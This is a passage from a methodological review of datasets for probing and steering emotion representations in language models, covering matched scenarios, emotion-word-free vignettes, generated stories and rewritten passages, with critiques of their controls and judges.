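Steering towards disgust, also a negative emotion, succeeded every time. The event also made a large difference. Sadness worked three times as often after bad news as after good news, and happiness fell from 100% to 60%. If the dataset had contained only bad events, Qwen would have looked easy to steer towards sadness. This result, from the model where the method did worst, is the best argument for SEV's three outcomes.

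Other studies have steered Qwen models towards negative emotions. Sun and colleagues found that steering along their valence axis works in both directions in the newer Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Yong and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the SEV study also used, and rated the emotional intensity of its replies from 0 to 100. Their strongest steering raised anger from 65.14 to 83.44, disgust from 54.69 to 77.75, sadness from 60.30 to 75.40 and fear from 77.80 to 86.37.

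Their test was much easier, though. The scenarios suited the target emotions, which is why even the unsteered replies scored 65 for anger. The circuit results above suggest that an event that fits the emotion can help a lot. It is also unclear what their directions contain. As the paper describes it, the method subtracts the average shift for each emotion before extracting that emotion's direction. This should remove much of what the neutral and emotional replies were meant to reveal.

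The choice of emotions may have contributed to Qwen's failure. If, to simplify, happiness has a pleasantness of +1, surprise 0 and the four negative emotions −1 each, the average of a row is −0.5. Subtracting it leaves +1.5 for happiness, +0.5 for surprise and only −0.5 for each negative emotion. The unpleasantness in the "anger" direction would then be a third the size of the pleasantness in the "happiness" direction, and might barely affect a model that strongly tends toward friendly replies. This would explain which emotions failed in Qwen, but not why the same subtraction worked in Llama or why disgust reached 100% in Qwen's circuits. Adding more positive emotions to the instructions would test whether the balance of positive and negative emotions matters.

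### The word in the instruction

Within a row of the grid, only the emotion word in the instruction changes, so every difference in the activations must come from that word. The model may represent anger as a concept, plan an angry tone, or just retain information about the word "anger", and the direction could include all of these.

Keeman therefore calls the circuits "prompted" and counts the study among those whose emotional content depends on explicit emotion vocabulary. This is only partly right for SEV, because its events contain no explicit emotion words.

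The steering results answer part of this objection. The direction made Llama reply in the intended emotion even when the prompt contained no emotion word, so it can't be just an inert trace of the word. But a direction that represents an instruction to sound angry would have the same effect. Saurez and colleagues obtained their directions from prefixes such as "Answer with anger", without any matched scenarios. Steering with them gave the intended emotion in 69.8% of replies, compared with 53.1% for asking the model to express it. In one case, steering turned a request to book a hairdresser's appointment into a rant in capital letters. Since directions from an instruction alone can steer this well, successful steering doesn't show that SEV's matching has isolated emotion.

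A control condition could put the emotion word in the same place without asking for the emotion, using a system message such as "The file is called anger. Reply normally." Running all 480 events with six such messages would take another 2,880 runs. If the anger direction scored about as high on these as on the original runs, it would mostly represent the word. The hidden-emotion dialogues in Claude suggest that suppressed anger may have its own representation, so a neutral mention is better than "Never reply in anger".

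Researchers could also request an emotion without naming it, for instance by showing the model two angry replies to unrelated messages and asking it to continue in the same manner. Finding similar directions with both methods would be more convincing than finding a direction with either one alone.

### Emotion or tone of voice

Wang and colleagues told the judge to "Focus on tone/attitude, not content valence." This instruction is sensible because a third of the angry replies concern good news, and a judge that considered content might reject them. But it also lets a reply pass on style alone, so harsh punctuation and a few insults may be enough for a reply to count as angry.

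How much style enters the direction depends on the instructions being compared. Yong and colleagues asked for "emotion words, descriptive phrases, figurative language" in the emotional replies and for concise, factual statements in the neutral ones, so their comparison also includes the difference between ornate and plain writing. SEV controls for style better because all six of its instructions specify an emotion and set the same length limit. Subtracting the row average removes the general difference between expressive and flat text, but not the style particular to each emotion, such as the bluntness of anger or the softness of sadness.

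Some researchers treat emotion as a kind of style. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) steers towards Ekman's six emotions with what it calls style vectors, a sensible approach for controlling how a chatbot sounds. Sun and colleagues go further with their "lexical mediation" hypothesis, which holds that steering valence and arousal changes behaviour because it directly raises or lowers the probability of particular words, such as those that begin a refusal. If the same is true of the SEV directions, they might produce angry words without representing anger in any broader sense. The accuracy figures measure tone, so they cannot show whether this is the case.

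It would help to add columns to the grid for styles that aren't emotions, with the model replying to the same events in capital letters, legal language or pirate speech. An anger direction that also scores high on cheerful replies in capital letters would have picked up shouting. Saurez and colleagues' template for emotions also works for pirate speech, so such styles should be easy to elicit with it.

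A smaller test uses the existing texts with no emotion instruction, which takes 480 runs. The good outcome of a scenario should score higher than the bad one on the happiness direction and lower on the sadness direction. However, scores at the last token of the input may mostly reflect the tone of the coming reply, which would bring the problem back, so researchers should also read the activations at the full stop that ends the event.

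A behavioural test could avoid tone altogether. In the first experiment of *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), a model repeatedly describes its experience in two imaginary zones with meaningless names such as "Zone K7". Researchers steer the model towards a positive or negative valence in one zone but not the other. They then stop steering and ask it to choose which zone to continue in, replying only with the zone's name. The same procedure could compare SEV's fear and anger directions. However, the descriptions stay in the conversation, so the model may choose based on their wording. To prevent this, researchers could steer the model while it reads fixed, neutral descriptions and keep the steered activations in memory for the final question.

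### Test items from the same mould

The percentages in the SEV paper imply a test set of 480 events, with 160 for each outcome. High accuracy on these events shows that the directions don't depend on the particular sentences used to compute them. But the test events were generated the same way as the originals, so they share the same themes, sentence pattern and tendencies of the model that wrote them. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the directions work on longer texts, third-person stories or messages from real users.

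Researchers could use SEV's eight themes for a harder test without writing anything new. They could compute the directions from seven themes, test them on the 60 events in the eighth, and repeat this with each theme in turn. A direction that succeeds on work, shopping and travel but fails on health probably contains something specific to the other themes.

The text part of the dataset by Xing and colleagues includes different writing habits by using three generators, Gemini, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL, to write stories about the same six emotions. Two other models and a few people could extend SEV in a similar way by writing new scenarios and outcomes to its rules. Researchers could then test the directions from each set on the other sets.

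The number of runs also makes the results look more certain than they are. All 2,880 runs come from 160 scenarios, and the 18 runs of each scenario share much of their text. Error margins should therefore be calculated over scenarios rather than individual runs, for example by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios and recomputing the accuracy.

### One model family as writer and judge

Models from one family wrote the SEV texts and judged the replies. Such judges can be biased. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Models also favoured answers from their own family by about as much, although that figure includes their own answers. Hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

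This favouritism should matter less in SEV, where the judge receives only the target emotion and a reply from Llama or Qwen. It never rates the scenarios and events that its own model family wrote. The greater danger is that a single family sets the standard for both what counts as a neutral scenario and what counts as an angry reply. If either standard is odd, nothing in the procedure would reveal it.

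The form of the question may matter even more, because the judge is given the target emotion and only answers yes or no. It could accept a contemptuous reply as anger in one run and as disgust in another, so 99% accuracy on both wouldn't show that the model expresses them differently. It would be better to hide the target and have the judge choose among the six emotions and "none". The wrong answers would then also show which emotions the judge confuses.

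*Who Judges Matters* (2026) addresses the judge's origin with a crossed design, in which judges from several families all rate the same answers and none rates its own. To use this design, SEV would need at least two families of writers and two of judges, with every judge rating replies to every writer's texts. If scores rose whenever writer and judge came from the same family, the researchers could measure the effect and correct for it.

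Agreement between model judges doesn't show that their ratings are accurate, because they may make the same mistakes. Yong and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of emotional intensity with ratings from two people and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For sadness, the two people agreed well with each other (a correlation of 0.841), but GPT-4o agreed less well with their average (0.574) than with Claude (0.658). Across all eight emotions, GPT-4o's correlation with the human ratings averaged 0.752. The exact values are uncertain because the comparison used only ten replies per emotion, sampled from three models' output.

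Human raters should therefore check part of SEV's results too. Ten replies from each of the 18 combinations of outcome and emotion would make 180 short texts, few enough for several people to rate in an afternoon. The raters could score each reply for all six emotions, without knowing the instruction, so that the scores would show when a reply expresses both anger and disgust.

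## Conveying emotion without emotion words

Researchers need texts that convey an emotion without using a word for it. In sentences such as "I was devastated by the loss", sadness and the word "devastated" always occur together, so collecting more of them can't show which one a probe detects.

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, borrowed a solution from clinical research, where short scenes called vignettes evoke an emotion through the situation alone. In one, a woman's kitchen table is set for two as usual. One plate is untouched and the coffee is cold. A man's photo and a small urn are opposite her seat. Most readers would recognise grief, although the text mentions no feeling. A program that counts emotional words would find only "cold", which describes the coffee.

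### How common the confound is

Keeman's claim that every earlier study used texts with explicit emotion words is too strong. One of the main sources for those studies is crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,600 event descriptions from *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2022). Its writers completed sentences such as "I felt anger when/because…", so their answers did not need to include the emotion word. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, which used this collection, gives "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" as an example of pride and "A housemate came at me with a knife" as an example of fear.

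*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) used 300 descriptions from ISEAR, a similar collection from a survey in which about 3,000 people described emotional events, and masked the emotion word wherever it gave away the answer. Only 28 descriptions, or about 9%, needed this. The count is rough and leaves out evaluative words such as "delicious", which are probably much more common.

Other teams have also banned emotion words, including Wang and colleagues for SEV, Sofroniew and colleagues for their stories, and *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, for its stories. In an earlier competition, held in 2018, emotion words were deleted from tweets and programs had to identify which of six emotions each missing word expressed. The winning system, described in *Amobee at IEST 2018* (Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich, 2018), scored 0.71 on a measure where 1 is perfect,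 so the rest of a tweet evidently reveals a good deal about the emotion.

Keeman adds a stricter ban on emotion words, neutral controls, and a direct test of how well emotion probes work without those words.

### The writing rules

Keeman wrote the first set of 96 vignettes without emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of internal states. A character may throw papers on the floor, but the text may not say that his blood was boiling. The vignettes cover Plutchik's eight emotions at their highest intensity: ecstasy, admiration, terror, amazement, grief, loathing, rage and vigilance. Each emotion has four vignettes in each of three topic domains. Grief, for example, follows a death, the destruction of a career or the end of a relationship, so grief cannot be identified by death alone. Another 96 texts cover the same domains but have no emotional content.

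Keeman then checked the vignettes against word lists, with 20 to 25 terms for each of six emotions and about 35 each of general positive and negative words. A text passed if it contained no emotion term and at most one positive or negative word. The "overwhelming majority" passed. The lists are short, and none of the six emotion lists covers admiration or vigilance. This check is good for catching a writer's slips, but it can't show that a text conveys the intended emotion or that no unlisted word reveals it.

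AIPsy-Affect, released a month later, includes the original vignettes and has 480 items in four parts.

| Part | Items | Design | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | 192 | 8 emotions × 6 domains × 4 | Conveying a strong emotion without naming it |
| Neutral controls | 192 | One for each vignette | Removing shared characters, setting and length |
| Moderate vignettes | 48 | 8 emotions × 3 domains × 2 | Testing whether a response grows with intensity |
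| Vivid neutral texts | 48 | Detailed scenes with nothing at stake | Testing whether a probe responds to rich description |

The vivid texts test what psychologists call discriminant validity, meaning that a measure of one thing should not also respond to something else.

Keeman's rules are more explicit. A rage vignette may not contain "furious", "livid" or "seething", related forms such as "fury", or phrases such as "lost his temper". Keeman checked each text against a much larger lexicon and rewrote any that failed. The six domains are financial betrayal, professional violation, medical or institutional failure, caregiving, inheritance and public witness. Each can plausibly produce all eight emotions. Financial betrayal, for instance, can cause rage at a thieving relative, grief over a lost inheritance or terror about a child's future, and reversing the outcome produces the positive emotions.

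The number of strong vignettes only doubled, from 96 to 192, although Keeman describes the dataset as a fourfold expansion. Each combination of emotion and domain still has four of them. Keeman estimated in the first study that comparing emotions across topics would take about three times as many vignettes, so the new set is probably still too small for some of the tests that motivated it.

### One matched pair

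To make a neutral control, Keeman keeps a vignette's characters, objects, setting, approximate length and sentence structure, but replaces whatever makes the situation emotional with something routine. The table shows one rage vignette and its control from beginning to end.

| Rage vignette | Neutral control | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Papers cover the floor where a man has thrown them | Papers cover the table where he has sorted them | Two words: "floor" and "thrown" become "table" and "sorted" |
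| One is his daughter's college fund statement | The same | Nothing |
| "Zero balance." | The balance has grown by four per cent over the quarter | A loss becomes a gain, and two words become ten |
| His brother signed for six withdrawals over nine months, each just below the reporting threshold | His brother co-signed the account, which shows six automatic deposits over nine months | Concealed theft becomes routine saving |
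| The latest is from the week his brother sat at this table and urged him to save more for the girl | The latest is from the week they met for dinner | A betrayal becomes an ordinary meeting, and 28 words become 12 |
| He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again | He checks the account on his phone, puts it aside and updates a spreadsheet | Hesitation becomes a chore |

The vignette has no word for anger. Readers understand what the brother has done only by combining the empty account, his signature and his advice to save more. A model that responds only to emotion words would have nothing to respond to. Topics such as money, family and college are the same in both versions.

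The match is looser in style. Both texts have about 80 words, but the vignette has eight sentences and the control has six. The vignette ends with three five-word sentences, while the control ends with one 24-word sentence. Writers often use short sentences in tense scenes, so a probe could learn to associate short sentences with emotion. The control also isn't entirely neutral. The growing savings and the brothers' dinner together are mildly pleasant, so the difference between the two activations could include some contentment as well as rage.

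A writer could give the control the same rhythm by having the man pick up a pen, put it down and pick it up again while adding figures. Both versions could also have the same opening, since throwing papers almost describes anger.

### Detecting emotion and telling emotions apart

The probe results come from the first set, with 96 vignettes and 96 neutral texts. Keeman tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt began with two solved examples, which contained emotion words, and ended with "Answer:". Keeman recorded the activation at that colon in every layer and trained probes on it. Since the examples were the same in every prompt, they can't help a probe separate the texts. Without them, the instruction-tuned 1B model did just as well at detecting emotion and slightly better at classifying it.

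The scores are AUROC values, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For a probe that separates emotional from neutral texts, AUROC has a simple meaning:

*AUROC = probability that a random emotional text scores higher than a random neutral text*

Suppose a probe gives three emotional texts scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three neutral texts 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The emotional text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an emotional and a neutral text, all except the pair of 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With eight emotions, researchers usually compare each emotion with the other seven and average the results.

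Probes separated the vignettes from the neutral texts with an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000 in all six models, reaching this level after 9% to 38% of the layers. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder. For comparison, Keeman used 80 texts from crowd-enVENT that do contain emotion words.

| Model | Eight emotions, with emotion words | Eight emotions, vignettes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.066 |
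| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.019 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.011 |

The paper compares these AUROC scores with a chance level of 12.5%, which applies to accuracy; chance for AUROC is 0.5. The scores are still far above 0.5, so the probes can distinguish the emotions without emotion words, at least within this set.

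How much the words help is less certain. Keeman attributes the drop, which was smaller in the larger models, to the missing emotion words. But the crowd-enVENT texts are also first-person reports by many writers, while the vignettes are third-person scenes by one. The vignettes also spread each emotion over three topics, whereas crowd-enVENT doesn't control for topic. After three rounds of collection, Troiano and colleagues noticed that sadness often led people to write about loss or illness, and joy about births. A probe could use these topics as a shortcut, so balancing them may explain part of the drop. A better test would add a sentence naming the emotion to each vignette, such as "He was furious" for rage, and compare the two versions.

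Disabling single layers gives some evidence that emotion words are a shortcut. When Keeman switched off the attention part of layer 9 in the instruction-tuned 1B model, classification accuracy fell by 52.5% on the texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the vignettes. An attention layer counted as critical if accuracy fell by more than 20% without it. This model had one critical attention layer for the texts with emotion words and 12 for the vignettes. Without the words, this small model seems to depend on more of its layers. But a harder task is also easier to disrupt, and the two Gemma models had no critical attention layer for either set.

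From these results, Keeman concludes that models have two separate mechanisms, one that detects whether a text is emotional and one that identifies which emotion it conveys. The probe scores alone are weak evidence for this, because a single mechanism could produce the same gap in scores. Choosing between two categories is easier than choosing among eight, and the probes had 96 examples of each category in the two-way task but only 12 of each emotion in the eight-way task.

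### Vivid descriptions with nothing at stake

The emotional vignettes are more vivid than their neutral controls, so the probe may have achieved its near-perfect detection scores by recognising rich description rather than emotion. Keeman tested this with 24 detailed texts about subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats, canal locks and a morning market. These texts have similar sentence structure and sensory detail to the vignettes and average 104.5 words, compared with 115.8 for the vignettes. None involves danger, urgency, moral questions or relationships between people.

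Keeman trained a probe on all 192 texts of the first set and applied it unchanged to the vivid texts. The score is the probe's estimated probability that a text is emotional.

| Texts | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Emotional vignettes | 0.999 |
| Matched neutral controls | 0.001 |
| Vivid neutral texts, all 24 | 0.040 |
| Vivid: routine processes | 0.003 |
| Vivid: technical subjects | 0.012 |
| Vivid: markets and other commercial scenes | 0.030 |
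| Vivid: natural environments | 0.113 |

None of the vivid texts crossed the 0.5 threshold. The highest score was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat, which may sound bleak. The mean score fell with depth, from 0.32 at the input to the first layer to 0.04 by layer 10. Some texts scored above 0.5 at that input, where activations reflect only individual tokens. These results make it unlikely that the probe responds to vividness alone, although Keeman ran the test only on the instruction-tuned 1B model.

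A combination of vividness and people could still explain the results. The matched controls have people but little drama, and the vivid texts are detailed but show no interaction between people. A probe that responds to *lively scenes about people* would therefore give low scores to both and high scores to the vignettes. The 48 vivid texts in AIPsy-Affect also lack interaction between people, with subjects such as a lathe cutting brass and a ship in coastal waters. Researchers could add detailed scenes in which people interact but nothing is at stake, such as a barber giving a regular customer the usual haircut while they discuss a new bus route.

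### The words that remain

A text without emotion words can still contain words associated with emotions. "Urn" names no feeling, but it occurs mostly in texts about death, so a model could associate it with grief without understanding the scene at the table. Keeman checked AIPsy-Affect for such words with three standard tools.

VADER, a program that adds up positive and negative words, found a clear difference between the vignettes and their controls (p < 10⁻¹³ when compared pair by pair). None of the 441 strongly positive or negative words it found names an emotion. The most frequent were "hand" and "block", and "death" and "died" appeared eight times each. Keeman replies that VADER responds to the situations, not to emotion words, and adds that its scores often have the wrong sign. The typical amazement vignette scored −0.45 and the typical rage vignette slightly above zero.

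This answers the objection that emotion words slipped in, but word counts might still separate the texts, as the VADER result suggests. A probe can use a word even if its sentiment doesn't match the emotion. If grim words are more common in the amazement vignettes, perhaps because they describe narrow escapes, the probe can learn to predict amazement from grim words.

The second tool, the NRC Emotion Lexicon, lists about 14,000 words with the emotions people associate with them. It matched 6.0% of the words in the vignettes and 7.1% in the neutral controls, so by this measure the wording of the vignettes is, if anything, less emotional. The matches also did not distinguish most of the emotions from one another.

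Keeman's last check used a small language model trained to classify emotions in Reddit comments. On average, it gave the vignettes a 0.439 probability of being emotional and their controls 0.236. But it chose the intended emotion for only 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% of a sample of texts with emotion words. Keeman interprets this as the classifier detecting emotion but failing to identify which one from the situation. However, random guessing among its seven labels would be right 14.3% of the time, so a score of 5.2% suggests another problem. The classifier has fewer labels than the dataset has emotions, and it favoured "disgust" for most of the dataset's emotions. Some vignettes may also not convey the intended emotion clearly, and checking this would require human readers.

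In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used a much larger dataset, about two million generated stories, to compute directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception. In a typical pair, no story contains the name of its concept. Directions computed from separate samples of stories agreed better when the two sides of a pair differed more in vocabulary, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.65 across three models. Pairs with similar vocabulary on both sides, such as loyalty and betrayal, were among the slowest to settle on a stable direction. A difference in subject matter could cause both the difference in vocabulary and the better agreement, so these results don't prove that the directions consist of vocabulary. But they do suggest that banning a few dozen words leaves most of the lexical difference in place.

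The relevant words may not look emotional. On ordinary documents, some of Hollowell's emotion vectors responded most strongly to citations or to contractions such as "don't" and "couldn't", none of which an emotion lexicon would flag. This is partly a general problem with looking at extreme scores, since random directions peaked on tokens that carry no concept 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors.

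A stricter check would be to train a simple classifier on word counts alone, with some domains held back for testing. If it can separate the vignettes from their controls in the unseen domains, the remaining vocabulary still reveals the label. Researchers could then replace the most predictive words in both versions and test whether the probe still works. For example, they might change "urn" to "wooden box" and put the same box in the neutral scene.

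Keeman says loathing has the highest risk of such leaks because its vignettes use dehumanising language, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem". The matched pairs, which Keeman argues control for this, can't do so fully because subtracting a control removes only what both versions share. A phrase that appears only in the vignette stays in the difference. Keeman's advice to treat loathing results with extra caution is sounder. Keeman gives a similar warning about admiration and amazement, whose vignettes may be more interesting than their controls.

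### What a perfect score can hide

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A probe that gives every emotional text 0.51 and every neutral text 0.49 has an AUROC of 1.000, and so does one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The perfect detection scores therefore can't show whether the 9B models represent emotional content more strongly than the 1B models, or whether removing emotion words slightly weakens detection. Keeman could have made the task harder by using milder situations. The moderate vignettes in AIPsy-Affect now make this possible, although they have no matched controls.

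A dataset can also produce high classification scores without determining a direction precisely. When Scherbakov and colleagues used only eight stories for each side of a pair, the directions classified new stories well, with median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93. But two directions for the same concept, computed from different sets of eight stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. The directions also depended on which language model wrote the stories. Directions from one model's stories classified another's almost perfectly (0.993 to 0.998), but the two models' stories produced directions with a similarity of only about 0.87.

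Keeman's first set has 12 vignettes per emotion and AIPsy-Affect has 24, both much closer to eight than to 128. Closely matched pairs may need fewer texts, because less irrelevant variation has to average out. Still, anyone steering a model with a "grief" direction from these vignettes should first compute it separately from each half of the set and compare the results.

### The missing readers

One person wrote every vignette in both sets, and no independent panel rated them. Keeman acknowledges this limitation in the first set but argues that checks against word lists found no keywords in the texts, that near-perfect detection scores show models treat them as emotional, that covering several topics reduces the influence of any one topic, and that the public release lets others check the texts. Keeman also plans to have several clinicians validate the vignettes in a follow-up.

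The word lists and the range of topics answer particular objections, but neither shows that a rage vignette conveys rage. Citing the detection scores as evidence is circular, because the vignettes are supposed to test what the models detect. Public release only makes an independent check possible. AIPsy-Affect, by the same author, still lists a replication with several clinicians as future work.

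Human ratings can change a set of vignettes considerably. For *Development and Validation of Verbal Emotion Vignettes in Portuguese, English, and German*, Wingenbach, Morello and colleagues (2019) wrote ten vignettes per category and tested them on students. They rewrote every vignette for which fewer than 80% of readers chose the intended emotion. In one anger vignette, a man tells the narrator's sister to stop eating cake because she is getting fat.

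Even after this screening, a new group of 59 English speakers chose the intended emotion for only 69% of the anger vignettes, compared with 78% for sadness and 86% for fear. They mistook anger for fear in 10% of cases and for disgust in 6%. Keeman cites this work for hit rates above 80% in anger, grief and fear, but only the Portuguese speakers exceeded 80% for all three. Given these errors on carefully screened vignettes, some of Keeman's unscreened rage vignettes may well read as shock or disgust.

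People in a situation may also not feel what a writer expects them to. When Troiano and colleagues asked people for events that had caused them no particular emotion, many described rather dramatic ones.

The missing check would not require many people. *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (2019) had five people read each description with the emotion word left out and choose the emotion its writer had most likely felt. Each person read ten descriptions. With the same numbers, 192 people could rate all the strong vignettes in AIPsy-Affect and their neutral controls.

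## Covering the same topics in every emotion: generated stories and rewrites

Matched vignettes are slow for one person to write, and Keeman's larger set has only 24 strong ones per emotion. Researchers who need hundreds of texts per emotion use a language model. To balance topics, they have it either write stories for every combination of emotion and topic or rewrite one existing text in several emotions. The stories can leave out emotion words, but their plots change with the emotion. Rewriting keeps the facts the same, but the new wording usually includes emotion words.

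### Stories for every emotion and topic

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories for each of 171 emotions on each of 100 topics. At around 120 words per story, that comes to roughly 25 million words. The topics are one-line premises such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence" and "A tenant receives an eviction notice".

The prompt bans the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and specifies a mix of first-person and third-person narration without repeated phrases. The emotion has to come across through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. This is looser than Keeman's rule, which excludes any description of internal states.

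One of the published "happy" stories breaks even the looser ban by describing a man's laugh as "surprised and delighted", since "delighted" is one of the 171 emotions. The full set of stories is not public, so Hollowell rebuilt it with the same prompt and writing model. Hollowell read 300 of the new stories and found none that used its own label or an obvious variant, but did not check for synonyms.

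Unlike the neutral openings in SEV, many of the topics are bad news, such as a rejected manuscript or a towed car. In 54 of the 100, somebody discovers, finds or learns something. Hardly any involve physical danger. Of the five published "afraid" stories, four are about work, family or a relationship, and one hints at a murder. Since all emotions share the topics, this doesn't favour one emotion over another, but it means the "afraid" vector comes mostly from social and professional fears.

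### What shared topics cancel

Treating an activation as a simple sum again shows what the design achieves:

*activation = emotion + topic + plot + chance*

For every emotion, 12 of the 1,200 stories, or 1%, are about an eviction notice. The average over all emotions also contains 1% eviction stories, so centring cancels the topic part exactly. The chance part, which includes details such as characters' names, shrinks with the square root of the number of stories, so with 1,200 stories it is about 1/35 of its size in a single story.

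Plot is harder to remove, because the model invents a plot to suit the emotion. Three of the published stories share the premise that someone finds their grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop.

| Emotion | Plot |
|---|---|
| Desperate | David can't pay his rent. While pawning his belongings, he sees the ring that his mother supposedly keeps in a safe deposit box. |
| Happy | Daniel spots the ring on a good day, buys it and plans an email to his siblings. |
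| Guilty | Thomas pawned the ring himself in Las Vegas and misled his fiancée about it. The wedding is in six weeks. |

All three stories contain a pawn shop and an heirloom, so those topics can't explain differences between the stories' activations. But only the desperate story involves poverty, and only the guilty one involves deception. In another premise, somebody has cut down a tree that the character planted as a child. In the "happy" version, the tree was cut down to make room for a children's hospital wing, and in the "guilty" version, the character failed to keep a promise to a dead friend to look after it.

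Averaging over many stories keeps only the plot details that recur. In all five published "guilty" stories, the character has done something wrong or been careless. If the other "guilty" stories follow this pattern, the "guilty" vector will include wrongdoing as well as guilt, no matter how many stories the researchers add. Using the same topics for every emotion therefore balances the subject matter only on average and doesn't remove the plot typical of each emotion.

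The vectors show a hint of this. Multiplying a vector by the model's output matrix shows which words the vector makes more likely. For "desperate", the top five include "bankrupt". This could come from money trouble in the stories, or just as well from a general link between desperation and ruin in Claude's training text.

Gestures can also signal the emotion in place of the banned words. In four of the 60 published stories (two "nervous", one "guilty" and one "desperate"), a character wipes sweaty hands on their jeans. In two of the five "surprised" stories, a character's jaw goes slack. The prompt's instruction to vary phrasing can only affect stories that the model writes in the same request.

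Hollowell's later study, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, repeats the test with static embeddings on six Gemma 2 models and again reports valence correlations of around 0.5. Vectors built this way depend only on which tokens occur in the stories and how often, so pleasant and unpleasant stories must differ in vocabulary despite the ban.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that each vector was most active mostly in passages that express the emotion or allow a reader to infer it. They take this as evidence that the vectors mainly represent emotion, though they think some dataset confounds probably remain. The result is evidence against a trace of the shared topics in the vectors. It is weaker evidence against a trace of plot, because the sentences that reveal Thomas's guilt also describe what he did with the ring.

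### Neutral text on the same topics

The same 100 topics also seeded neutral dialogues, in which a person asks an AI assistant for information or help with a task. The prompt bans all emotional content, including pleasantries such as "Great question!". Hollowell's version has 500 dialogues, five per topic. Both studies used the dialogues only to remove common variation from the finished vectors (neutral-component projection).

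The dialogues would make poor controls for individual stories, because a direction computed from sad stories and neutral dialogues would include the difference between fiction and chat. The topics may not match well either. The prompt combines a topic, such as an eviction notice, with an instruction to avoid emotionally charged topics entirely. It also includes an instruction to write some dialogues about programming or factual questions, which have little to do with most of the premises.

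Neutral *stories* on the same topics would be a closer match. With 50 topics and 12 stories for each pairing of topic and emotion, 12 emotions require 7,200 stories, and a neutral set adds only 600. But neutral stories are hard to write, because a character who learns from a DNA test that they were adopted and shows no reaction will seem calm or numb rather than neutral. The published "calm" stories are already similar to this. In one, a man reads that his colleagues have cancelled his surprise party, breathes evenly and turns to his next report. If the neutral stories resemble the calm ones, subtracting them will remove part of the "calm" direction. It would be safer to choose topics that can be uneventful, such as the neighbour's fence.

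### Smaller sets

Most studies don't need 205,200 stories. *Reading Between The Lines* uses five stories for each combination of 23 emotions and 25 topics, which gives 2,875 stories, or 125 per emotion. In experiments by Scherbakov and colleagues, 128 stories per side were enough for separate samples to give nearly the same direction, so 125 is a reasonable number if the stories are similarly varied.

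Van der Ben and colleagues used only nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories for all 171 emotions. Nine stories can cover at most nine topics, and averaging them reduces random variation only to a third of that in a single story. They still found clear valence axes, probably because each axis pools information from all 171 vectors. A single vector, such as the one for "envious", would be much noisier.

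A study of valence alone can use a simpler design. For *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 56 first-person passages for each of eight states and 96 neutral ones, all two to four sentences long. The positive states are contentment, flow engagement, relief and serenity, and the negative ones are distress, frustration, weariness and dread. The researchers subtracted the average negative activation from the average positive one. The published examples are grouped by state rather than topic, but some settings recur, such as a full inbox under both serenity and distress.

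The states are less well balanced. Three of the four positive states are fairly calm, while three of the four negative ones are tense, so the valence direction may represent calmness as well as pleasantness. The researchers built a fast/slow direction with the same general procedure and found it nearly perpendicular to the valence direction, which is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. But a slow scene can still be tense, like the passage about watching the floor numbers in a lift on the way to see the boss. Adding passages about excitement and sadness would address the problem more directly.

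### One text in several emotions

Rewriting avoids the problem of changing plots, because the facts come from an existing text. The largest example is the corpus in *Reading with Intent* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025), a study of how a passage's tone affects a model's ability to answer questions from it. Language models rewrote 370,920 Wikipedia passages in 11 emotions or tones: anger, condescension, disgust, envy, excitement, fear, happiness, humour, sadness, sarcasm and surprise.

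The corpus contains about 3.6 million rewrites. A complete set would have about 4.1 million, so some passages lack a distinct version in at least one emotion. Anyone using the corpus for matched comparisons should first drop the incomplete groups.

For each passage and emotion, the researchers chose one of five models at random to do the rewriting, so on average no emotion is tied to one model's writing habits. Other studies could easily do the same. A possible weakness is that each emotion had its own prompt, which the researchers revised after reading the output, so some of the differences between emotions may come from the prompts.

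The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two frequency distributions are identical, to measure how far the wording had moved from Wikipedia. The divergence was 0.3 for single words, 4 for two-word sequences and 11 for three-word sequences. They attribute the larger changes to emotional tone. But most three-word sequences are rare, so any thorough paraphrase would probably score high too.

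### Finding an emotion subspace

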